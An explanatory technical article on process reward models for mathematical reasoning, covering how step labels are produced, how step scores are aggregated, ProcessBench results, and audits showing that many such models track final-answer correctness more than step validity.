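# Shortcut cues learned by discriminative process reward models

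## How step classifiers are trained and what a shortcut would be

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution, usually a language model's solution to a mathematics problem. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several candidate solutions, or as the reward when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. A discriminative PRM is a classifier that outputs its scores directly, while a generative PRM first writes a critique and derives its scores from that text. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) survey both kinds in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* and find the discriminative kind attractive where speed matters. However, a discriminative PRM produces no text that could show a user what a score is based on.

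A high score is supposed to mean that the step is valid, that is, correct given the problem and the steps before it. Researchers have found that the scores often track other features that tend to accompany valid steps, such as a correct final answer, an early position in the solution, or a certain length or style.

### Inputs, outputs and two related models

Take a small problem. Pens come in packs of 6; Maya buys 4 packs and gives away 9 pens; how many does she have left? A solution might run: "4 × 6 = 24", then "24 − 9 = 15", then "The answer is 15". A discriminative PRM takes in the problem and this text and puts out three numbers between 0 and 1, one at the end of each step:

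$$r_i = R_\theta(p, s_1, \dots, s_i)$$

Here $p$ is the problem, $s_1$ to $s_i$ are the steps so far, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The model is normally a language model with a new job. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained theirs to predict a label after the last token (word-piece) of each step, so that one pass over the solution yields every score. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, replaced the layer that predicts the next token with two linear layers that output a single number. The usual training loss is cross-entropy:

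$$L = -\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \,\right]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the training data mark step $i$ as correct and 0 if not. Nothing in this formula refers to arithmetic or logic. Any feature of the text that helps to predict $y_i$ lowers the loss, whether or not it has anything to do with validity.

An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained to predict only whether a solution reaches the right final answer. Lightman and colleagues labeled every token in a solution as correct or incorrect based on its final answer, and used the score at the final token as the solution's score. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that when such a model scores an unfinished solution, it acts as a value model, estimating the probability of eventually getting the answer right.

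Zhang and colleagues distinguish a PRM, which evaluates the current step, from a value model, which predicts future success. The two scores can differ because a valid step can be useless, like the remark that 24 is an even number, and a wrong step can be harmless if a later one corrects it. In practice, sources define PRMs inconsistently. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) ties PRM labels to whether the step is correct, and not necessarily to whether the solution is on the right path. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) also treats the score as the probability that a step is correct, and lists as a limitation that PRMs give no guidance about future steps. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the PRM's step reward as the probability of a correct final answer given the steps so far, which is the definition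 of a value model.

### Where the step labels come from

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) classifies label sources as human, automated or semi-automated. Most of the models in the later experiments learned from human labels, Monte Carlo completions, or another language model's judgments.

Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that is false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step before it got the label "correct", and that step and everything after it got "incorrect". This produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues' dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions, each label positive, neutral or negative. In the main phase of collection, annotators stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step.

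The PRM800K labellers had no worked solution to compare with, but Lightman and colleagues gave them the true final answer to help them clear up misunderstandings. Knowing the answer could tie their step labels to whether a solution ends correctly, but the choice of solutions weakens that link. The team deliberately selected wrong-answer solutions that their current best PRM had rated highly, so only 14.2% of the solutions in the dataset end correctly, while 73.1% of the steps are correct. Many correct steps therefore appear in solutions that fail, which makes the final answer a poor guide to the label.

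**Monte Carlo completions.** Human marking is expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced it with sampling. They cut a solution off after step $i$, had a language model (the "completer") finish it $N$ times, and compared the $N$ final answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the true answer $a^*$. The soft label is the share of completions that come out right, and the hard label is 1 if at least one does:

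$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad y_i^{\text{hard}} = 1 \text{ if some } a_j = a^*, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

This procedure bases every label on the final answer and never inspects the step itself. Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the estimate as "anchored to the final target". The last step already states the answer, so there is nothing left to complete, and the label is whether that answer is right.

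Suppose the pen solution had begun "4 × 6 = 25". Most completions would end at 16. If one of eight made another mistake, or silently corrected the first, and ended at 15, the soft label would be 1/8 and the hard label would be 1, so a false statement would enter the training data as a correct step. More sampling makes this worse for hard labels. If a completer has a 20% chance of recovering from a given wrong step, and its attempts are independent, the hard label is positive 59% of the time with four completions and 83% of the time with eight. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they checked 160 steps by hand. Hard labels were 86% accurate at $N = 4$ and became less accurate as $N$ grew, which they attributed to false positives. A correct step can also be labeled wrong if the problem is difficult and a weak completer fails every time.

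Zhang and colleagues nevertheless kept the lenient rule, under which a step counts as correct if at least one of eight completions succeeds. When they required a larger share of completions to succeed, their models got worse. A cruder automatic scheme, listed in *SPRM* (2026) as "outcome broadcast", labels every step with the verdict on the whole solution.

**A language model as judge.** The third method is to prompt a strong language model to check each step. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on questions from fourteen subjects. The prompt included the true answer and definitions of good and bad steps. When they checked a sample from 30 questions by hand, they agreed with 83% of the judge's "no error" verdicts and 70% of its "error" verdicts. With a simplified prompt that left out both the answer and the definitions, agreement fell to 7% and 62%.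 The sample is small, and because both were removed together, the test doesn't show how much of the drop came from removing the answer. Still, the drop is a reason not to assume that a judge's labels are independent of the final answer just because the judge looks at the steps.

### From step scores to one solution score

To compare whole solutions, a developer has to turn $n$ step scores into one number. The rule for doing so is the aggregation, and four rules are common:

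| Rule | Solution score |
|---|---|
| Minimum | $\min_i r_i$ |
| Product | $r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_n$ |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i$ |
| Last step | $r_n$ |

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given correct steps before it, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. The product also penalises length. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, and twenty give 0.36, even though every step has the same score. Lightman and colleagues noticed this slight bias against solutions with many steps and used the product anyway. It selected a right answer for 78.2% of their test problems, against 77.6% for the minimum, which rates a solution by its weakest step. One low score has less effect on the mean. Nine steps at 0.95 and one at 0.05 still average 0.86.

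Multiplying step scores makes little sense for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, because each score estimates the same event, success at the end, and the product counts it repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues argue that the last score is the natural choice for these PRMs, since it takes the entire solution into account. In their tests, last-step scoring worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for those trained on human or judge labels. They add that a PRM used for last-step scoring no longer serves its original purpose.

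The standard use of a solution score is Best-of-N, which means sampling $N$ solutions to a problem, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. As an evaluation, Best-of-N measures how often the kept solution has the right final answer, regardless of its steps. A model would therefore get the best possible result if it ignored the working and recognised right answers perfectly, and it could lose a point for rejecting a solution that reached the right answer through faulty working.

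### ProcessBench

*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test that grades the steps. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to problems from GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH, and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level training marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution as error-free. Each solution had at most five annotators, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. These annotators, too, could see the reference solutions and answers.

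The model under test has to name the first wrong step or declare that there is none. For a PRM this means choosing a threshold and taking the first step that scores below it. Where a PRM gave only raw scores, Zheng and colleagues set the threshold at the value that worked best on the GSM8K problems. They then computed two accuracies, $A_e$ on solutions with an error (where only the exact step counts) and $A_c$ on solutions without one, and combined them as a harmonic mean:

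$$F_1 = \frac{2 A_e A_c}{A_e + A_c}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on error-free and erroneous solutions, so it stays close to the lower of the two. One PRM that the Qwen team trained on the Math-Shepherd data accepted 95% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions but located the error in only 4% of the erroneous ones. Its F1 is 7.7, while an ordinary average would be 49.5.

Best-of-N and ProcessBench can rank the same models in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 solutions with both Monte Carlo completion and a judge, then trained a PRM on each set of labels. The Monte Carlo model was slightly ahead in Best-of-8 (65.9% against 65.3%) but clearly behind on ProcessBench F1 (40.1 against 46.5). A PRM trained on about 264,000 human-marked samples from PRM800K had the lowest Best-of-8 result, 64.9%, and by far the highest F1, 56.5. The Best-of-8 gaps are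 too small to rank the models reliably, but the ProcessBench gaps are large enough. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses ProcessBench, and reports an average F1 of 56.6 for a supervised PRM and 70.5 for the Qwen team's released model.

### What a left-to-right model has to go on

Most PRMs process text from left to right, like the language models they are built on. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the score of step $t$ therefore depends only on the problem and the steps up to $t$, so its derivative with respect to any later step is zero. In the pen solution, changing "The answer is 15" to "The answer is 14" does not affect the scores of the first two steps.

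The written answer can directly affect only the scores of the step that contains it and any later steps. It usually appears in the last step, so earlier scores can reflect it only by predicting it, for example from the problem's difficulty or how the work is going. The claim that "the PRM looks at the answer" can be literally true of the last step. If the step scores are combined by taking their minimum or product, one low score there is enough to give the whole solution a low score, even when every other step scored well. When applied to earlier steps, the claim can only mean that the PRM behaves like a value model.

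The same limit may explain an odd result from Uesato and colleagues. Their ORMs were trained only on final answers, but their predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with their training labels. If a solution starts well and later goes wrong, its outcome label is "incorrect". A model that has seen only the valid early steps will reasonably give them a high score, which matches the step labels. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to their dataset, GSM8K. On those easy problems a right answer nearly always comes with sound working, which brings the two kinds of label closer together. The result is still evidence against assuming that a model trained only on answers cannot judge individual steps.

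The bidirectional model adds a second pass that processes the steps in reverse order, starting with the one that contains the answer. This raised average F1 on ProcessBench from 24.6 to 30.2 for a small base model. It also removes the guarantee just described, because the written answer can now influence the score of every step.

### Shortcut cues and how to test for them

A shortcut cue is a feature that is associated with the "correct" label in training data but does not make a step valid. Such features arise unintentionally. In all four parts of ProcessBench, solutions with an error have more steps on average than those without (8.6 against 7.4 in Omni-MATH), so the number of steps carries some information about correctness. The convention of marking every step after the first mistake as incorrect also gives late steps more "incorrect" labels than early ones, so a classifier can lower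 its loss by giving late steps lower scores regardless of their content. These cues often help on data that resemble the training set. They become a problem when the regularity no longer holds, because the solutions come from a different language model or because someone is training a language model to raise the score.

The final answer is a special case because it is a shortcut cue for a PRM meant to check steps but the intended target for a value model. Some researchers argue that it is a good target in its own right.

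Researchers look for shortcuts with two kinds of edit. A label-preserving edit, such as rewriting "24 − 9 = 15" as "Taking 9 from 24 leaves 15", changes a solution but not its correctness, so the score should stay the same. A label-changing edit, such as replacing that step with "24 − 9 = 16", makes a step wrong or irrelevant, so the step's score should fall. Neither is enough alone. A model that gave 0.9 to everything would pass every label-preserving test, and a model that marked down any unusual wording could pass many label-changing ones, because edited steps often read a little oddly. Liu and colleagues recommend adding such perturbation tests to the usual benchmarks because they can expose stylistic and positional bias.

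For the final answer, the informative comparison is between the validity of the working and the correctness of the result. The pen problem gives four cases:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid working** | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 9 = 15; the answer is 15 | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 9 = 15; the answer is 14 |
| **Invalid working** | 4 × 6 = 25; 25 − 9 = 15; the answer is 15 | 4 × 6 = 25; 25 − 9 = 16; the answer is 16 |

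An ideal step checker gives a low score to every invalid step, while an ideal answer checker gives a low score only to a wrong final answer. If the solution score is the minimum step score, both accept the solution with valid working and the right answer, and both reject the two solutions with wrong answers. The step checker rejects even the one with valid working, because "the answer is 14" does not follow from "24 − 9 = 15" and so is an invalid step. The checkers disagree only on the solution with invalid working and the right answer, where two slips cancel, which the step checker rejects and the answer checker accepts.

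The two models' step scores also differ in the solution that ends at 16. The step checker's score drops at "4 × 6 = 25", while the answer checker's drops only at the last line. ProcessBench detects this difference because it requires the exact location of the first error, which Best-of-N does not.

Valid working with a wrong answer can distinguish a step checker from a value model on a hard problem, where most attempts may fail even after a sound opening step. That step should get a high score for validity and a low score for expected success. The problem here is too easy to show this difference.

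ProcessBench has natural examples of most of this. Half of its solutions (1,700) have wrong answers. The other 1,700 have right answers, and of these, 521 contain at least one wrong step and 1,179 are free of errors. The share of right-answer solutions that are flawed rises with difficulty, from 3.5% in GSM8K to 51.8% in Omni-MATH, so a test on easy problems will rarely distinguish a model that checks steps from one that checks answers. The benchmark has no solutions with a wrong answer and no marked error, because Zheng and colleagues discarded the few they found (under 1%). The 521 flawed solutions with right answers are the critical cases. Among the open PRMs that the Qwen team tested on them, only the team's own two found more than half of the errors.

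## Final-answer correctness: the Qwen team's audit of open models

In January 2025 Zhang and colleagues used the 521 flawed solutions with right answers to audit eleven PRMs, seven of them released by other groups. The audit grew out of poor results from PRMs that the team had trained on Monte Carlo labels, using more data than PRM800K contains. These PRMs chose solutions no better than a majority vote did, and they were much worse at locating errors than a PRM trained on human labels. Zhang and colleagues concluded that many PRMs had come to judge the final answer more than the steps, a change they called a "process-to-outcome shift".

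### A near tie on one measure and a wide gap on the other

The team started with about 500,000 problems with known answers. It sampled six to eight solutions to each from its own math models, which have 7 billion (7B) or 72 billion (72B) parameters, and labelled every step by running eight completions from it. It trained one PRM on the hard labels, another on the soft labels, and a third, for comparison, on the human labels in PRM800K. The team then used each PRM to choose among eight solutions to every problem in seven test sets, based on the product of the PRM's step scores, and also tested each PRM on ProcessBench.

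| Method | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PRM, Monte Carlo hard labels | 65.5 | 40.2 |
| PRM, Monte Carlo soft labels | 64.4 | 40.2 |
| PRM, human labels (PRM800K) | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Majority vote, no PRM | 66.2 | – |

As in the team's comparison on 860,000 solutions, the PRM with hard Monte Carlo labels scored slightly higher than the one with human labels in Best-of-8 (by 0.6 points) and far lower on ProcessBench (by 16.3). The Best-of-8 lead is fragile because most of it comes from one test set, Minerva Math (40.1 against 37.1). On the other six sets, the two PRMs differ by 0.1 points on average. The PRM with soft labels also scored below the one with human labels in Best-of-8.

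The ProcessBench gap also varies by subset. On GSM8K, the PRM with hard Monte Carlo labels was ahead, 77.0 to 68.2. On OlympiadBench, it was behind, 17.9 to 50.7, and accepted only 28.0% of the error-free solutions. Those solutions all have right answers, so a PRM that accepted any solution with a right answer would have accepted them all. The low acceptance rate fits a value model better, since even a valid step on an olympiad problem often has a low chance of leading to a right answer.

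*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026, reports a wider reversal. It compares a model trained on a fifth of PRM800K with a value model trained on data that labelled every step with the verdict on the whole solution. The value model scored higher in Best-of-N, 73.9 to 69.1 (averaged over six solution generators and several values of $N$), but lower on ProcessBench, 37.6 to 56.6. It led in Best-of-N with all six generators, though one accounts for more than half of the total lead. The experiment also used the last step's score as the solution score for every PRM, which favours a value model.

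The same work also reports a contrary result. It proposes a PRM that estimates, for each step, the chances that it breaks valid reasoning and that it repairs an earlier error. The model combines these estimates into a probability that the reasoning is valid at the end, and the outcome label applies only to that final probability. Trained on outcome labels alone, this model scored 74.2 in Best-of-N, and its F1 of 56.2 on ProcessBench almost matched that of the PRM trained on human step labels. Much of the value model's shortfall on ProcessBench may therefore come from copying the outcome onto every step rather than from using outcome labels at all. However, the outcome data had already gone through a filter meant to remove doubtful cases.

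### Right answers reached through wrong steps

Zhang and colleagues attributed the disagreement between the two measures to solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps. They checked a sample of right-answer solutions from their 7B math model by hand and found that a substantial share contained errors, and the share was larger on harder problems. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that 26.28% of a closely related model's right answers rested on flawed reasoning, as judged by the language model Claude. Best-of-N gives full credit for such solutions, so missing the errors doesn't lower a PRM's score.

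The audit measured how often each PRM found the erroneous step in the 521 ProcessBench solutions of this kind. Zhang and colleagues averaged the results over the four problem sets, which contain 7, 94, 161 and 259 cases, so the 7 GSM8K cases count as much as the 259 from Omni-MATH. The last column below weights every case equally, using counts derived from the published percentages.

| PRM | Published average (%) | Share of all 521 cases (%) |
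|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 27.8 | 16.5 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 27.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen team's PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Qwen team's PRM trained on PRM800K | 38.2 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 58.1 | 65.6 |

Skywork-PRM-7B has the best published average among the PRMs from other groups because it found 4 of the 7 GSM8K errors. The 72B model's lead over the 7B model grows from 4 points to 10 because the 72B model found one fewer GSM8K error. The team's two released models are still well ahead, followed by the PRM trained on human labels, and the rest find about a fifth of the errors or fewer.

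Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B's 13.9% counts only the solutions in which it marked the exact step where the error occurs. It can also fail by marking a different step, so the score doesn't measure how often a right answer misleads it. RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, trained by roughly the Math-Shepherd method, is not lenient, since it marks errors in 57% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions. It still scores only 7.5% on the flawed OlympiadBench solutions with right answers.

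The audit does not include a comparison with errors that lead to wrong answers, but the published figures allow one. Zhang and colleagues also report each PRM's accuracy on all erroneous solutions, so subtracting the right-answer cases leaves the wrong-answer ones. Each cell below gives the percentage of errors located when the answer is right, then when it is wrong. GSM8K has too few cases to include.

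| PRM | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13 / 19 | 14 / 15 | 15 / 14 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 27 / 47 | 14 / 19 | 13 / 14 |
| Qwen team's PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data | 10 / 21 | 4 / 8 | 1 / 5 |
| Qwen team's PRM trained on PRM800K | 50 / 48 | 32 / 37 | 28 / 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68 / 68 | 48 / 58 | 56 / 55 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 77 / 74 | 63 / 70 | 64 / 65 |

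Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B is almost as poor at locating errors when the answer is wrong, so its 13.9% mostly reflects weak error detection in general. Skywork-PRM-7B does show a large gap on MATH, and the team's own PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data shows one on all three sets.

These PRMs work from left to right, so even these gaps can't come directly from the written answer unless the error is in the last step. More likely, the gaps arise because the errors differ. If the solver later undoes a mistake, or the mistake never affects the result, many completions would also recover from it. Monte Carlo labels therefore tend to mark the mistake as correct, and a PRM trained on them learns to do the same.

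Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, designed their test to compare flawed solutions that had right answers with flawed solutions that had wrong ones. They started with sound solutions and damaged the reasoning but kept the answer, by shuffling the steps, deleting an essential one, removing a premise from the problem or substituting a circular argument. The controls were sound solutions and solutions with both flawed reasoning and a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave the correct verdict on 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, 67.8% of the flawed solutions with right answers and 79.3% of the sound ones.

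That 26-point gap is compatible with the even results for the same PRM in the table above because the two tests measure different things. Sun and colleagues test whether a PRM can tell that a solution is flawed, while ProcessBench requires it to locate the error. If the answer is wrong, a PRM that missed the original error can still reject the solution at the last step, which earns credit in Sun and colleagues' test but not in ProcessBench. The gap probably overstates the effect of the answer, though, because the kinds of flaws differ between solutions with right and wrong answers. A missing step leaves no false statement to detect, and the 195 people who took a version of the test were close to chance on those cases. Overall, they were 80.3% accurate on flawed solutions with wrong answers and 74.5% accurate on flawed solutions with right ones.

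### The lowest score at the final step

To see how much the last step matters in Best-of-N, Zhang and colleagues recorded where each PRM's lowest step score fell in all the Best-of-8 candidates from their 7B math model. The lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40% of solutions for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and both versions of EurusPRM. The share was much lower for the team's own released PRMs.

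Suppose a PRM scores two five-step solutions to the same problem like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Solution B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Solution B scores higher than A on each of the first four steps, but A wins under both the minimum and the product because of the last step, which states the answer. B would need a last score above 0.85 to overtake A under the minimum, or above 0.71 under the product. If B's answer is wrong, a perfect step checker would also choose A, since B's last step would be invalid.

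A second example shows why Zhang and colleagues prefer last-step scoring for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels. Suppose such a PRM gives a five-step solution scores of 0.40, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.98, and a three-step rival 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45. Taking the minimum ranks the rival higher (0.45 against 0.40), and so does taking the product (0.135 against 0.123). But the last scores, which estimate the chance that each answer is right, are 0.45 for the rival and 0.98 for the longer solution. The longer solution's early scores were low because most of the work remained, and that uncertainty no longer matters once the solution is complete.

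The team's results support this advice less clearly than its summary suggests. Last-step scoring helped the team's own PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data, which reached 65.4% in Best-of-8 against 64.3% with the product. It made almost no difference to Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B (64.1% against 64.2%) and hurt RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B (63.1% against 64.9%). When the candidates came from a 72B model, all three did better with the product, though sometimes only slightly. The argument holds when scores are well-calibrated estimates of success, which may not be true of released PRMs.

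Zhang and colleagues conclude from the position of the lowest scores that these PRMs work more like ORMs in practice. The figure of 40% looks high, since a lowest score placed at random would fall on the last of six or seven steps about 15% of the time. Zheng and colleagues found that many first errors in ProcessBench come early, within the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH and mostly between the second and sixth on the olympiad-level sets. But those solutions come from twelve models, and half of the solutions have wrong answers by design. Nobody marked the errors in the Best-of-8 candidates, so the 40% can't be compared with the true distribution of errors.

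The lowest score also may not mark the first error. If a PRM outputs 0.95, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, it has located an error at step 2, but its lowest score is at the last step. Training on labels that stay "incorrect" after the first mistake encourages this pattern. The Qwen team removed every step after the first incorrect one from its training data, so its PRMs weren't trained on such labels, and this alone might explain some of their lower share. In a flawless solution, the lowest score could be a harmless 0.97 among scores of 0.99, but it is still counted.

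Sometimes the first error is in the last step. A solver might correctly find one root of an equation and then wrongly conclude that it is the only one. Every earlier step is correct, so an accurate step checker would mark only the conclusion as wrong.

The measurement therefore shows that the answer step often decides the selection, but not that the earlier scores are independent of the working. A value model would produce the same pattern, because its estimate settles near 0 once the solution states a wrong answer, and developers who set out to predict the final answer would regard that low score as a success. For EurusPRM, the result nearly follows from the design, since its makers derive the step scores from an ORM. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shift to developers tuning PRMs for Best-of-N, but they didn't test this explanation. They compared finished models from several groups and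 did not train one model with and without that goal.

A PRM that behaves like an ORM isn't necessarily poor at finding errors. The team's own 72B ORM, run on each solution one step at a time, reached an average ProcessBench F1 of 38.9. This was higher than six of the seven PRMs from other groups, although all seven are far smaller.

### Consensus filtering

The team's remedy is to filter the training data. They label each solution by Monte Carlo completion, then have a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, check the same solution step by step. They keep the solution only if both methods place the first error at the same step or both find no error.

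In the pen solution "4 × 6 = 25; 25 − 9 = 15; the answer is 15", the Monte Carlo label for the first step is "correct" if one of eight completions from that step reaches 15. The judge marks the step as wrong, so the two methods disagree and the solution is discarded. If the solution had ended at 16 and no completion had reached 15, both methods would have marked the first step as wrong and the solution would have been kept.

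Agreement between the two methods is informative because they make errors for different reasons. Monte Carlo labels depend entirely on the true answer, while the judge's prompt contains only the problem and the solution. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) argue that a judge who knows the answer tends to pass flawed steps when the result is right and fail sound steps when it is wrong. Generative PRMs trained on labels from a step-by-step majority vote over sixteen checks without the answer reached an F1 of 67.5, compared with 66.4 for labels from a judge with the answer and 63.9 for labels from a single check without it. Knowing the answer may bias a judge, but in this experiment it helped more than it hurt when the alternative was a single check without the answer.

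About 40% of the Qwen team's 860,000 solutions survived the filter. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on the surviving solutions clearly beat one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and roughly matched one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 results hardly changed. In a larger run, where half of 3 million solutions survived, the team found that hard and soft labels performed alike before filtering, but hard labels performed much better afterwards. The team argues that soft labels make right and wrong steps harder to distinguish. If five of eight completions from a valid step succeed, its soft label is 0.625, as though the step were partly wrong.

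The released models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, were trained on filtered hard labels and reached average F1 scores of 73.5 and 78.3. The best PRM from another group reached 42.1. The filter can't account for the whole improvement, because on the 860,000 solutions it only brought a PRM to about the 46.5 reached with judge labels. The larger pool of data probably contributed a good deal. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* re-ran the 7B model and reported an average of 70.5, with nearly all of the difference in MATH (67.3 against the original 77.6).

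The released PRMs improved less at choosing answers than at detecting errors. In Best-of-8 they scored 67.6% and 69.3%, above the majority vote's 66.2%, but the team's 72B ORM scored between the two, at 68.9%. With 64 candidates per problem, on a somewhat different group of test sets, the ORM beat the 72B PRM, 60.5% to 59.2%.

Filtering also removes disputed solutions instead of correcting their labels. Solutions that recover from a wrong step are especially likely to be disputed, so the filtered data should contain few examples of the case the audit examined. The released models handle this case better than one might expect, as the comparison of right and wrong answers showed, but far from perfectly. *Beyond Correctness* ranked right-answer solutions by PRM scores, mainly from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and discarded the lower half. This removed 65.88% of the flawed solutions, compared with about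 50% for a random cut, and reduced the flawed share from 26% to about 18%.

The 2025 scores are no longer the best for PRMs of this size, though the gains since then have been small. The survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) lists ActPRM-X, which builds on the Qwen team's 7B model and has an average F1 score of 76.0 on the four sets, against 73.5 for the original. The largest gains are on MATH and OlympiadBench. These averages measure how well a PRM locates errors in ordinary solutions, and a PRM can score well on them while still responding to other cues. In later tests, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was vulnerable to added steps.

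Large reasoning models, which write out their checks, score higher than PRMs on ProcessBench. OpenAI's o1-mini had an average F1 of 87.9 in the Qwen team's comparison. But these models also miss more flawed solutions when the final answer is right. Sun and colleagues tested nine of them, and all nine caught at least 97.4% of flawed solutions with wrong answers. When the answer was right, GPT 5 caught 51.6% and the best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%. In four open-weight reasoning models, Sun and colleagues also replaced the internal activations produced by a valid final answer with those produced by an invalid one, which flipped a substantial share of the verdicts. This is direct evidence that the answer influences the verdict in those models. The Qwen team's audit of PRMs included no such intervention.

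## Models built to predict the final answer on purpose

The Qwen team treated dependence on the final answer as a fault because it wanted its models to check steps. Other developers set out to build models that predict the final answer.

### The case for predicting success

In the Game of 24, a player must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. With 1, 1, 4 and 6, the step "1 + 1 = 2" is valid, but it leaves 2, 4 and 6, which cannot make 24. The step "1 × 1 = 1" leaves 1, 4 and 6, which can. A step checker gives both steps the same high score because both are valid. A program choosing which one to continue needs an estimate of how likely each is to lead to 24.

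Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, built a value model for this purpose. They labelled every step of each sampled solution with the verdict on its final answer and trained the model to minimise squared error. For a partial solution $x$, the best possible score is then the average label:

$$f^*(x) = \frac{\text{number of training solutions that start with } x \text{ and end correctly}}{\text{number of training solutions that start with } x}$$

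This formula estimates the chance of success from $x$. A search that kept the highest-scoring partial solutions solved 78.7% of the puzzles, while a majority vote over 100 complete attempts solved 11.7%. But the estimate is only good if many training solutions share $x$. Few long mathematical solutions share more than their opening, so the model usually trains on a single 0 or 1 for each partial solution and has to generalise from similar text. In doing so, it can learn a shortcut cue even though the target is legitimate.

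Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue directly against rewarding correctness. Step rewards exist to help a solver find right answers, they say, and a solver may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to get there. They reward progress, the change in the chance of success:

$$A_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$$

where $V_t$ is the chance of a right answer after step $t$. Suppose a search can keep only one of two partial solutions. The last step took one of them from 0.60 to 0.55 and the other from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by $V$ keeps the one whose last step did harm. Setlur and colleagues add a multiple of $A$ to $V$, which can reverse the choice.

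Rewarding progress also gives no credit for padding. The changes in value over a solution add up to its final value minus its starting value, so a hundred remarks like "24 is an even number" add nothing to the total, whereas a reward of 1 for each valid step would add 100.

In tests on Gemma 2 models, search with the combined score was over 8% more accurate than using an ORM to choose among finished solutions, though some of that gain may come from searching step by step. Reinforcement learning with the combined score needed only one-sixth to one-fifth as many samples as with an ORM alone.

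The argument is even stronger for agents, language models that take actions towards a goal, because an action such as opening a file is neither true nor false. *AgentPRM* (2025) therefore scores actions by expected future success and by progress between steps. For mathematics, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) also defines a step's quality as the chance of success from the partial solution, which suits a search that must choose between partial solutions before they are finished.

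### Finding errors from drops in predicted success

A value model can still be used to find errors. The example below uses invented scores for two solutions to the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of 3 or 5. The right answer is 47.

| Step | Solution A | Predicted success | Solution B | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5 | 0.62 | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5 | 0.62 |
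| 2 | 7 numbers are multiples of both | 0.25 | So 33 + 20 = 53 numbers qualify | 0.58 |
| 3 | 33 + 20 − 7 = 46 | 0.02 | That counts 6 numbers twice, so the answer is 47 | 0.98 |

Solution A counts 7 numbers as multiples of both, but there are only 6. Most continuations would carry the 7 forward, so predicted success falls from 0.62 to 0.25. Solution B's second step is also false, but most continuations would correct the double counting, so the prediction barely changes. A rule that flags drops larger than 0.1 finds A's error and misses B's. Both predictions may be accurate, but ProcessBench would count B's as a missed error.

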